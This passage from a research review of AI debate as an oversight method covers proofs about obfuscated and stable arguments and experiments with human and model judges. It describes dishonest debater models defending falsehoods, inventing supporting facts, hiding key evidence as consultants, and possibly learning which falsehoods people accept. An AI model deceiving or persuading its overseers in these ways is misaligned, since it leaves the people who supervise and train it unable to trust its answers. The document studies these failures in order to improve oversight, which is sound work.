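Bob can give the same figures when Alice is telling the truth. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true, and Bob gives each of them a probability of 99% but gives the main claim zero. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.01 on any subclaim Alice picks, so she can't get him penalized much for the lie.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. A split of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, regardless of how the errors depend on one another. When all 100 subclaims must be true, the smallest possible ρ is 100. When the conclusion needs support from only a majority of studies and two thirds of the studies support it, ρ is 4.

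A small case shows how stability lets Alice win. Suppose a drug works if at least two of three studies are sound. All three are, and Alice says the drug works. A wrong conclusion would take errors in two of the three studies, so ρ is 1.5. With one round of splitting, the weights are 0.44 for the opening reward, 0.67 for the consistency check in step 4, and 1 for the person's verdict.

| What Bob does | Opening reward | Consistency check | Person's verdict | Alice's total |
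|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Says 20% for the drug, then the truth about the studies | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Says 20% for the drug, then gives studies matching figures | 0.09 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

In the last row, Bob can keep the drug at 20% only by giving at least one study 47% or less. Alice picks that study, the person finds it sound, and Bob loses at least 0.53. Lying raises his opening reward by only 0.35, so he does best by telling the truth.

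The theorem shows that if Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can get an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) whatever Bob does, where *d* is the number of rounds. If she answers only 70% of questions correctly, Bob has a strategy that limits her to about 70% of that amount, even if her arguments are unstable. As a result, both debaters' rewards favor true answers.

This is an average-case guarantee. Lying often is a losing policy over many questions, but the verdict on any particular question can still be wrong. The guarantee also depends on the order in which the debaters choose their strategies. Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob chooses the best reply to it (a Stackelberg equilibrium), because Bob's figures must suit the particular Alice he faces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest updating Bob several times in training for each update to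 Alice.

Alice's answers at such an equilibrium are right more than 1 − 5*ε* of the time if she can answer the subclaims, her arguments are stable on nearly all questions, and both players play close enough to optimally. The last condition can be very strict. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and three rounds, each player's reward must be within about 0.00004 of the best available. A more stable argument loosens this requirement a lot, because the requirement depends on the fourth power of ρ.

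### Does this solve the original problem?

Beth Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, praised the theorem but argued that it shouldn't much change views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for debate. The 2020 work was about how to tell a true long argument from a false one. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then many true arguments also fail. In Barnes's view, the difficulty had always been completeness, meaning that true arguments should be able to win, and the new protocol doesn't solve the 2020 examples.

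Irving agreed in his reply, and the post had already said that the protocol doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. The objection looks correct, but the theorem still matters for accuracy. An obfuscated argument could win under the older rules and leave the user with a wrong answer, whereas under the new rules Alice can't gain from one on average. If she can't find stable arguments for the truth either, her reward stays below a known threshold, so the developers can see that training has failed.

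Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice can build a stable argument by majority vote whenever each claim has enough independent evidence. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, so ten studies that reuse one faulty dataset look like ten pieces of evidence even though they all fail together. Mathematical proofs are also a bad fit, because one wrong step can ruin the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs by machine and using prover-estimator debate for less exact claims.

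Barnes saw two ways the original problem might still be manageable. First, it might be rare in practice, because obfuscated arguments are hard to build or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. Barnes allowed that the honest side in the 2020 debates may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a better protocol might distinguish arguments where the debaters would notice a flaw from arguments where they wouldn't. For example, mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about primality testing is right, but they have no similar intuition about where the factors of RSA-2048 lie.

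So far, neither debater has known where the flaw is. Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes similar debaters, such as two copies of one model, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or at least the material she worked from. He expects that if Alice is a much stronger model, she will find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

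### Rejecting fragile arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Bob no longer gives probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her list must imply her answer by a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the list. If the sensitivity is above a limit ρ, Alice loses at once.
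3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using odds that depend on the structure of the argument. They repeat the process on that subclaim.
4. After *d* rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if she was right about it.

Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that has written a social science paper and must defend one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most published papers in the field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the assumption fails this test, no more than half of the papers support it, so Alice has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all papers. Bob picks one paper at random from the two thirds that she counted, and his chance of picking a wrongly counted one is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or one in four.

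If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, one false claim among the 50 is enough to overturn the majority. Bob would have only a 2% chance of picking it, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive. The table shows this calculation for 99 papers.

| Papers that Alice counts as supporting | False ones needed to overturn the majority | Bob's minimum chance of picking a false one | Sensitivity |
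|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

With a limit of 4, Alice must claim at least 66 papers. If the true number is 55, she loses even though the assumption has majority support.

The sensitivity in the last column is the *fractional block sensitivity*, which also equals the smallest ρ for which a split is stable. A set of subclaims is a block if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every block weighs at least 1, and the sensitivity is the smallest total weight that allows this. With 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a block, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

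Bob then picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false subclaims must include a block, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. The false subclaims therefore have a total weight of at least 1. All the subclaims together weigh at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. He needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

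Over *d* rounds, his chance of following false subclaims all the way down is at least 1/ρ^*d*. Suppose each claim has 99 subclaims and the debate is three rounds deep, so the complete argument has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. With ρ = 4, one run has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing a lie, so the debate needs on the order of 4³ = 64 runs. 64 runs expose the lie about 63% of the time, and 293 runs expose it 99% of the time. Each run uses one human judgment and requires Alice to state 297 subclaims. Even 293 runs involve at most about 87,000 subclaims, less than a tenth of the full argument. Doubly-efficient debate would use one human judgment in total, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 claims.

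The new guarantee is also stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. It applies to every question separately, and each debater has a *dominant strategy*, one that works whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and stay within the limit always wins, and Bob can use the same strategy against every Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, since Bob doesn't have to keep adapting to Alice's latest strategy.

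### A limit on what rules can achieve

Li and colleagues' lower bound for black-box judgment applies to arguments with *d* rounds of splitting, where every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the claims at the bottom are all different questions. Any method of checking such an argument needs on the order of ρ^*d* judgments, the same order as their protocol uses. This is true even if Bob is honest, works with the judge and can see the complete argument.

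The proof shows that, for any plan that makes *m* judgments, there is a set of bottom claims whose reversal would change the conclusion, but the plan has at most an *m*/ρ^*d* chance of checking any of them. If it checks none of them, it can't distinguish the true argument from the false one. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, being right 99% of the time in both cases takes at least 63 judgments, so the protocol's 293 runs are within a factor of five of the best possible. This lower limit counts both the judgments that Bob predicts for himself and those that people make, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate using a single human judgment.

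Handling more fragile arguments would therefore require more structure, such as the algebraic structure that Chen and colleagues assume. When the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, their verifier needs only one query, even for a fragile computation. This holds against cheating provers with limited computing power. Any database can be converted into such a polynomial. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical single-prover methods could be adapted to human judgment.

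They also wonder whether Bob could exploit the limits of Alice's abilities. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested a similar idea in 2024, in which Bob challenges Alice to solve a related problem whose answer he already knows. For example, if Alice says that a huge number has no factors in some range, Bob could multiply two large primes and ask her to factor the result. Her failure would show that she can't tell whether such claims are true. The post reports that this idea works in some cases and fails in others.

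How much this matters depends on how often real questions lack a stable argument, and experiments have provided little evidence about that. Irving wrote in the 2025 discussion that experiments since the original paper, whether they used debate or another method of oversight, had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He wanted more debates with human participants and datasets built to provoke obfuscated arguments. Barnes recommended having well-trained judges study each debate closely and checking whether they reach the right answer very reliably. An experiment designed only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many examples, which pushes researchers towards cheap, shallow ones.

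In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau suggested questions such as whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, where the debaters can see the textbook's proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would then have to argue that the real proof is more natural for a textbook, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

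## Do people judge more accurately after reading a debate?

Barnes and Christiano ran their physics debates to find out which tactics work. Measuring how often judges are right takes many more debates, on questions whose answers the researchers already know. Researchers at New York University therefore used reading comprehension questions. Someone who has read a 5,000-word story knows things about it that a person who hasn't read it can't work out, so the reader can stand in for a strong AI and the other person for its judge.

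### Short debates about stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read science fiction stories and argue, in up to 500 characters, for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with one to three excerpts from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to look through the story, chose between the two answers. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the excerpts, and adding the arguments didn't help.

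The writers had worked separately, so neither side answered the other. A follow-up later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of rebuttals, allowed five minutes per judgment, and used only the better half of a pool of 32 judges. These judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and the excerpts, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, which is not a significant difference. The judges had the excerpts in both conditions, so the comparison measures what argument adds once a judge has the evidence.

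Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, got a similar result with claims that people had written to fool fact-checkers. Their 80 crowdworkers were right 59% of the time unaided, 73% with ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and 74% with an explanation by ChatGPT. But ChatGPT reached the wrong verdict on 22% of the claims, and on those, people who read its explanations were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help. Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for both sides raised accuracy on those claims to 56%, but lowered it on the other claims from 87% to 73%, because people could no longer just accept a verdict that was usually right. Overall, the two-sided arguments did no better than the Wikipedia paragraphs. ChatGPT sometimes invented facts to support the false side, such as that a baseball manager ranked third in career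 wins when he ranked fifth.

### A story the judge can't see

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made the gap between debater and judge much wider by hiding the whole story from the judge, while the debaters could read all of it. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of exact quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round. For comparison, the team ran assigned consultancies, in which the lone expert had twice the space per turn.

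Most of the 19 participants were students on the university's debate team, and six were members of the research team. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and 74% of the 96 consultancies (p = .04). Debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy four months after debates had begun and the pool of participants changed in between. In 2024, Khan and colleagues also found that debate helped human judges in a hidden-passage experiment where the debaters were language models.

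It's less clear why debate helped. The judges started with almost no idea of the answer, so one well-chosen quotation could settle the question. In a debate, one side always has a reason to show the judge that quotation, whereas a consultant defending the wrong answer has a reason to leave it out. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The opponent in a debate may therefore have helped by finding evidence rather than by making the judge better at checking arguments. Requiring a consultant to quote the best passage for each answer might have helped about as much.

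Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), yet their judges were less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge can believe an unsupported claim in a debate if the opponent fails to refute it, whereas a lone consultant has to prove everything. If so, debate would help judges check claims. But a dishonest consultant can quote at length from the wrong pages, so the amount of text doesn't show whether debate improved checking or only gave judges more useful quotations. A group of judges who saw only the debaters' quotations would have helped to settle this, but the experiment had no such group. Parrish and colleagues did include one, and in their experiment the excerpts accounted for the whole benefit.

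Here, as in the 2018 image experiment, the debaters had seen more than the judge but didn't necessarily reason better. The judge could also rely on quotations being genuine, but outside a reading test, a judge often can't tell whether a debater has made up its evidence.

### Judges who already have a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people already have strong opinions about, unlike an obscure science fiction story. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, and asked them to judge, for example, whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued both sides over three rounds, using sources the researchers supplied, and the judges could ask questions.

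| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Debate, mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, skeptics | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Consultancy, skeptics | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Each format had 448 sessions. Overall, judges' accuracy was ten points higher after debates than after consultancies, but among skeptics the difference was under five points and not significant. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates.

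Debate's lead depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. Judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the true answer and 37% of the time when it defended the false one. The consultant defended the true answer in half the cases. If it had done so in about 70% of them, and judges had responded in the same way, they would have matched the debate's 70.1%. Many chatbots are right more often than that on questions like these. The experiment therefore supports debate as a protection against a bad adviser, but provides much less evidence about whether a user with a good one should switch.

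It was also a milder test of bias than it sounds. The skeptics were nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges before reading anything, so their general views had little effect on how often they judged these claims correctly. Debate still raised both groups' accuracy by seven points.

### The 2026 experiment

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a larger study about false beliefs, with 507 participants (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements that followed from them.

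On supersonic aircraft, for example, the false general statement is that nobody has built a reliable one. The two specific statements are about American policy in the 1970s. The true one says that the government banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one says that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up when supersonic travel proved unworkable. Anyone who believes the false general statement will find the false specific statement more natural.

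Each participant said which general statement they believed, chose between the two specific statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words and had to argue from its general statement throughout. Participants judged only one debate, so they couldn't get better with practice.

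The 92 people in the main debate condition started at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. They started this low because the researchers balanced the sample so that about half the participants held the false general belief. Of the 45 who held it, only 20% chose the true specific statement, compared with 61.7% of the 47 who held the true belief. Starting near 50% leaves room for a debate to correct people or mislead them, and lets the researchers count both. Because the sample was balanced, these percentages don't show how accurate an ordinary member of the public would be.

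After the debate, accuracy was 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen people had switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four had switched the other way. In consultancy, where 80 other people questioned a single copy of Opus 4.5 that defended an assigned answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 people switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet average confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

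The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. People with the false general belief started at 20% in this condition but at 30% to 38% in the other four, so the debate group happened to have more room to improve. Two further groups also read the debates and answered again before discussing them, so their results also help in estimating the effect of reading a debate.

| Participants | Right before | Right after the debate | Switched to right | Switched to wrong |
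|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Later talked with other people (127) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Later talked with two models (105) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |

The gains in the second and third rows are not significant separately, but the combined total of 58 corrections against 25 mistakes would be very unlikely by chance. A gain of about ten points is therefore a smaller estimate than the published headline, but better supported. This gain came without verified quotations, since the debaters could assert whatever they liked.

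Even so, people who had read the debate chose the false statement about four times in ten, so training a model on their verdicts would often reward falsehoods.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of reading a debate transfers to a different question. They had another 89 participants answer one question, read a debate on it, and then answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The second figure was not significantly better than guessing, with a confidence interval from 49% to 67%. Whether the benefit transfers remains open. Carro and colleagues treat the result as a sign that it does, because 58.4% is close to the main condition's 57.6%, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference of 13 or 15 points between the two conditions in either direction.

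### Votes and discussions

Readers who were more confident in their verdicts were right more often. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who put their confidence at 85 or more. This confident group made up a little over a quarter of the sample. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts, but would then have none on most questions.

A group vote can take people's confidence into account without excluding anyone. Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted, though the participants never met. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant (p = .028).

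Part of this gain comes from majority voting. If three people are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 65% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, their majority is right only about 43% of the time. Voting moves accuracy further from 50%, so a debate that raises individual accuracy from below 50% to above it will look more effective in groups. The same participants improved by 19 points when scored by majority vote but by 13 when scored individually. The groups' higher final accuracy is still real, and useful to anyone who can use three judges.

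Discussion didn't significantly improve people's accuracy. When two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by five points. When one person talked with two models that argued for opposite answers, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is not a significant change.

### Models as judges of the same debates

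The paper's title contrasts people with "weaker AI models", meaning models weaker than the debater. Eight of these models judged the debates, first without any instruction about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
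| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were significant. (Consultancy significantly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.) The contrast with people is less clear than the title suggests. The five larger models' training data probably included most of these facts, so a debate could add little new information and could still lead them to abandon a right answer. The three small models favored whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side went first and 42.4% when the false side did.

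Carro and colleagues wrote false beliefs into the models' instructions so that the models would start from them, as half the people had. Among judges with the false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. They told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, and they acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model handled that conflict. Assigned views improved accuracy in the COVID-19 study, where GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time as an ordinary judge and 78.5% when it played participants whose profiles the debaters could see. Carro and colleagues suggest that the beliefs they assigned may have overridden what the models already knew more than the views in the COVID-19 study did.

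Panels of models did little better than single ones. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some given the true belief and some the false one, neither kind of vote improved significantly after the debate. Requiring the copies to agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Under this rule, they mostly adopted the majority's answer, with 53.8% of judges in the minority changing their answer, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. Increasing the panel from three to seven didn't help either. The exception was a panel of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personal profiles, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment varied the models and profiles together, so it can't show which mattered.

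### Two answers, short debates and untrained debaters

In all of these experiments, one of two answers was right and somebody argued for it, so a judge could succeed by spotting the weaker case without understanding the stronger one. Some participants in Si and colleagues' study did this when ChatGPT, asked to defend a false claim, conceded that it was false. Judges in the hidden-passage study likewise did better when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because its arguments for wrong answers were noticeably weak. On an open question, both debaters may be wrong, in which case choosing between them cannot give the right answer.

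The debates were also short, at about 600 words for those by Opus 4.5 and an average of about 1,000 for sessions in the hidden-passage study. An obfuscated argument needs space for many plausible steps, so these experiments could hardly have detected one. The short length also hurt the honest side. In debates between students, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

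The students had debated competitively and the models were following a prompt, but none of them had trained to win these particular games. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in the student debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, so practice might lead to more accurate verdicts. Michael and colleagues also found that judges were right more often with students than with GPT-4 in debates (84% against 78%) and less often in consultancies (74% against 80%). They read this as a sign that a debater's skill makes judges more accurate when there is an opponent and less accurate when there isn't. The pattern fits the theory, but neither difference was statistically significant.

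Training would also make debaters better at defending false answers. Opus 4.5 had to defend falsehoods that the researchers had written. One was that reliable supersonic aircraft don't exist, which its opponent could rebut by mentioning Concorde. A debater that trained on human verdicts and chose its own answers could learn which falsehoods people accept.

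## Does debate help a weaker model judge a stronger one?

In a training run, a model would judge most debates instead of people. Using a model weaker than the debaters as the judge also makes experiments much cheaper, and it can stand in for a person overseeing a system smarter than themselves. Debaters could help such a judge by showing it evidence it hasn't seen, or by helping it reason about evidence it already has. The early successes mostly came from showing it new evidence.

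### Evidence the judge can't see

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the hidden-passage experiment with two copies of GPT-4-Turbo as debaters. Each debater wrote 16 drafts per turn and submitted the one that a model rated most persuasive. Debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit.

| | Model judge right | Human judges right |
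|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered more than half of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading the story.

Khan and colleagues also tested how more persuasive debaters affect the judge's accuracy. They made 20 debaters from four models by varying how many drafts or revisions each could produce. They then ran a tournament and rated each debater by how often the judge picked its answer, which requires no answer key. On a separate set of questions, each debater argued against a copy of itself. The judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters, because their persuasiveness increased more when they defended right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, since most of their improvement was in defending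 wrong answers.

This result is encouraging for debate as a training method, because training would also push models to be persuasive. But picking the best of several drafts selects only mildly for persuasiveness, and the debaters had already been through RLHF, which tends to make models better at arguing for the truth.

It's also doubtful that the arguments contributed much to the judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues point out that in this experiment, judges who saw only the quotations did better than judges who also saw the arguments. That matches what Parrish and colleagues found with human judges.

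### The same question in front of everyone

If debate only passes on evidence, it won't help much when the judge has all the evidence but can't work out what follows from it. Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Those six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was used for the debaters, and four models were each tested as the judge.

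Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine sets. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, the results were much less clear.

| Judge | Debate against answering alone, article hidden | Debate against answering alone, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = .037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = .1) |
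| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Even where debate helped judges who could not see the article, every judge did better by reading it. On the image questions, debate made no significant difference.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself, so the debaters couldn't reason better than it could. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are therefore the fairest test, and debate helped them little or not at all. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, results were similarly mixed for the model judges, which could often answer without help.

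Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw that the judge missed. The theorems assume that the judge can check a single step reliably, and in these debates it often couldn't. In another 12 debates, about common misconceptions, half of the errors came from ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer.

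Several changes that seemed likely to help did not make the judge more accurate. Three rounds of debate were no better than one, picking the best of four drafts was no better than using the first, and asking the judge to reason before its verdict either made no difference or reduced its accuracy. More persuasive debaters raised the judge's accuracy somewhat on questions about an article hidden from the judge, but hardly at all on other tasks. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models get little training in judging debates compared with answering questions, so training the judge might help.

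### Consultants who choose their own answer

Debate's consistent win over assigned consultancy is less impressive than it looks because the baseline is so weak. A coin flip decides which answer the consultant argues for, which discards the consultant's own opinion, the most useful thing it has to offer. When Gemini 1.5 Pro could choose its own answer to the text questions with nothing hidden, it chose the right one 84% of the time. A judge that always agreed with it would therefore have scored 84%, compared with 50% when the answer is assigned.

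Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that researchers should compare debate with a consultant that chooses which side to argue, even if they don't trust the consultant. If training rewards the consultant for convincing the judge, and the truth is usually easier to argue for, the consultant will learn to choose the true side even if it has no other reason to be honest.

Open consultancy can in principle beat debate. If true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's impression of any particular argument varies widely and unpredictably, a judge comparing two arguments will be right only a little more than half the time. A consultant that chooses the side that is more convincing on average will always choose the true side, and the developer can use its choice as the answer without asking the judge.

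One of the researchers who had used assigned consultancy replied that debate can have the same advantage, because a debater trained on the judge's verdicts would also learn to open with the answer most likely to win. He defended assigning sides by coin flip as a way to measure how much information a procedure gives the judge, which is hard to do when a judge can score well just by agreeing. Another commenter doubted that the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood when nobody argues back. If it isn't, a dishonest consultant can mislead the judge every time when it chooses its side, but only half the time when its side is random.

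Assigned consultancy is a useful baseline for studying how an opponent changes the information the judge gets, but a developer deciding whether to use debate needs to know whether it beats a consultant that can choose which answer to argue for.

Kenton and colleagues tried this by selecting the transcripts in which the consultant happened to be defending the answer it would have chosen. The judges were about as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. Overall, the opponent lowered accuracy on the hidden-article questions. On the other questions, it made little difference to the strongest judge's accuracy and lowered that of weaker judges.

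### A critic that may agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported clearer gains against a consultant that chooses its own answer, with nothing hidden from the judge. In their version of debate:

1. The proposer solves a problem.
2. The critic, a copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it.
3. Both speak for two rounds. Neither sees what the other is saying in the current round.
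4. A weaker model from the same developer reads everything and decides whether the solution is right.

In consultancy, the proposer explains its solution and there is no critic. Another baseline gives the judge only the solution. The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. Test cases or an answer key determined whether each solution was correct. On their own, the debaters solved 61% to 74% of the problems, and the judges solved 13% to 65%.

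Elasky and colleagues score judges by *macro-F1* instead of accuracy, so that a judge can't do well by accepting nearly everything. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the labels "right" and "wrong". A label's F1 score is twice the number of times the judge used it correctly, divided by the sum of the number of times the judge used it and the number of solutions that deserved it.

The table gives two invented judges, each with 75 right solutions and 25 wrong ones.

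| | Accepts everything | Accepts 60 right and 5 wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 80% |
| F1 for "right" | 150 ÷ 175 = 0.86 | 120 ÷ 140 = 0.86 |
| F1 for "wrong" | 0 | 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.43 | 0.76 |

The judges' accuracies are close, but their macro-F1 scores are far apart.

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added three pairs on mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The next table gives macro-F1 for all eight pairs, on a scale of 0 to 100. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

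| Problems | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate without rebuttals | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
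| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In the original five pairs, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points for both the larger Qwen pair and the Gemini pair, and by 15.7 points for the Claude pair. The difference was not significant for the other two. Most of the improvement in those first three pairs came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right ones it rejected barely changed.

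In mathematics, Elasky and colleagues count the gpt-oss pair as a success because debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points. But the judge scored just as well when it saw only the solution. Hearing from the proposer lowered the judge's score, and adding the critic only restored it. Debate clearly scored above both consultancy and the solution-only baseline in four of the eight pairs.

The size of the gains also depends on the prompt and the measure. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair on code fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might favor debate. Consultancy makes judges say "right" more often, and macro-F1 is lower for a judge that strongly favors one label, even if the judge is only guessing. Elasky and colleagues checked this for the same pair on code. Judges that guessed at random,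 but said "right" as often as the real ones did, would score 49.8 for debate and 48.7 for consultancy, so this effect explains only about one point of the 14-point gain.

In plain accuracy, debate beat consultancy by 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points for the three successful pairs. These figures are probably better for comparing this work with other experiments, and they're still substantial.

### When a critic helps

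Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under a condition with two parts.

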